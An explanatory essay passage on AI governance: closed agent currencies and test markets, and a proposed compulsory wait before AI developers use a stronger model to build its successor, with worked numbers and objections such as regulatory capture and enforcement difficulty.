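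One proposal is to give agents a separate currency. Suppose 200 firms buy $1 million of credits in total, and the market's operator requires human approval to convert more than $50,000 a day back into dollars. If agents bid up the price of computing time and the price then collapses, the firms can lose the $1 million but not the rest of their money. People review large conversions back into dollars, which are few enough to examine, instead of individual trades.

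But agents' work also crosses the boundary, and the currency doesn't make that work safer. If a hospital's agent buys a bad forecast of how many beds it will need, patients suffer regardless of how the agent paid. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, and add that no single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy is. A firm that keeps its agents inside a restricted market loses business to firms that don't, so all of them would have to agree to the restriction.

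A closed market is more practical as a place for tests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-risk industries may need to test agents in one before letting them trade outside. Microsoft's simulated marketplace shows that this can work, since it revealed that agents tend to take the first offer, and no real customers lost money. But such tests can only find problems that their designers thought to simulate.

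The same paper proposes using agent currency to make markets fairer by giving every user's agent the same number of credits to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result would count as fair if no user preferred what another had ended up with, a test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. But Tomašev and colleagues recognise that more capable agents may still bid better. In Anthropic's office market, all participants had $100, yet those with the stronger model got better prices.

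### A compulsory wait for AI developers

When an AI company trains a stronger model, its own research agents can start using it that day to help build the next one. They have no purchasing panel to convince, so the human adoption bottleneck hardly slows them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a legal speed limit at this point, under which developers would wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

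Parekh summarises five proposals for companies at or near the frontier, including the wait. Developers would also have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and to accept testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a model. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety could not go ahead.

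A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the old model in the meantime. Suppose the next model takes 180 days of research with the old model, and the new model makes that research either two or ten times as fast.

| Speed of research with the new model | Days to the next model, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
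| Twice as fast | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| Ten times as fast | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

If the new model doubles the pace of research, a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens each generation by a third to a half. If it speeds up research tenfold, each generation takes 4 to 5.5 times as long. The wait slows progress most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is the situation Amodei worries about. Even if the new model did the research instantly, a developer could complete only about four to six generations a year, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

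Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version. During that time, safety and security teams can use a new model, but it can't be used for research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times, the difference between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 suggests pressure from investors. There is also pressure from competitors. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

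Anthropic used the six weeks partly to move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many of the issues were serious or how many its staff would have found anyway. Parekh adds that Anthropic's models found many of the issues, so part of the benefit came from using AI during the delay.

The wait would also delay the benefits of the next model, though a hospital could still use a model already on sale. If those benefits are worth $100 million a day and the model arrives 40 days late, the delay costs $4 billion. That would be worth it if the wait reduced the chance of a $400 billion disaster by at least one percentage point. Nobody can estimate the cost of the delay or the reduction in risk well, and someone who thinks such a disaster is nearly impossible will reasonably reach a different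 answer from someone who puts the risk at 10%.

A law could also help countries that don't adopt it. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the example where research doubles in speed, American developers would lose three to four months of progress a year to a 60- to 90-day wait. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks these developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers didn't wait and nothing else changed, that lead would disappear in one and a half to four years.

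Catalini and colleagues describe this rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be safer if both slowed down. An international agreement could change that, but each side would need a way to check the other's compliance.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs but the many makers of small, specialised models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A $10 million audit would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $20 million.

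This is a good argument against requiring such audits from everyone, but Amodei would limit the rules to frontier models. That limit may not last. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. If Congress extended the rules to these models, Sacks's objection would apply in full. Extending the rules could also reduce outside scrutiny, since Catalini and colleagues point out that independent researchers can test an open model without relying on its developer's word.

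The waiting period looks less like regulatory capture than the audits do, because it places the heaviest burden on whoever has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. But it would also slow a challenger that had just overtaken Anthropic, so it could help the leading companies keep their positions.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a reason to distrust voluntary limits and have legislators set the rules. Amodei also says he wants legislators to set them, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

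Another weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends on schedule whatever people have found. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggest instead that developers should have to prove their safeguards work before crossing the next capability threshold. This is closer to the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, and it gives developers a reason to do the checking. But it is harder to verify than a 90-day wait, because people have to agree on what counts as proof.

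Enforcing even a fixed wait would be difficult. Legislators would have to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Evaluators would also have to know what the new model was being used for, since the same coding agent might both fix a billing system and improve training software. They could find out from its logs, but they would probably need AI to read them.
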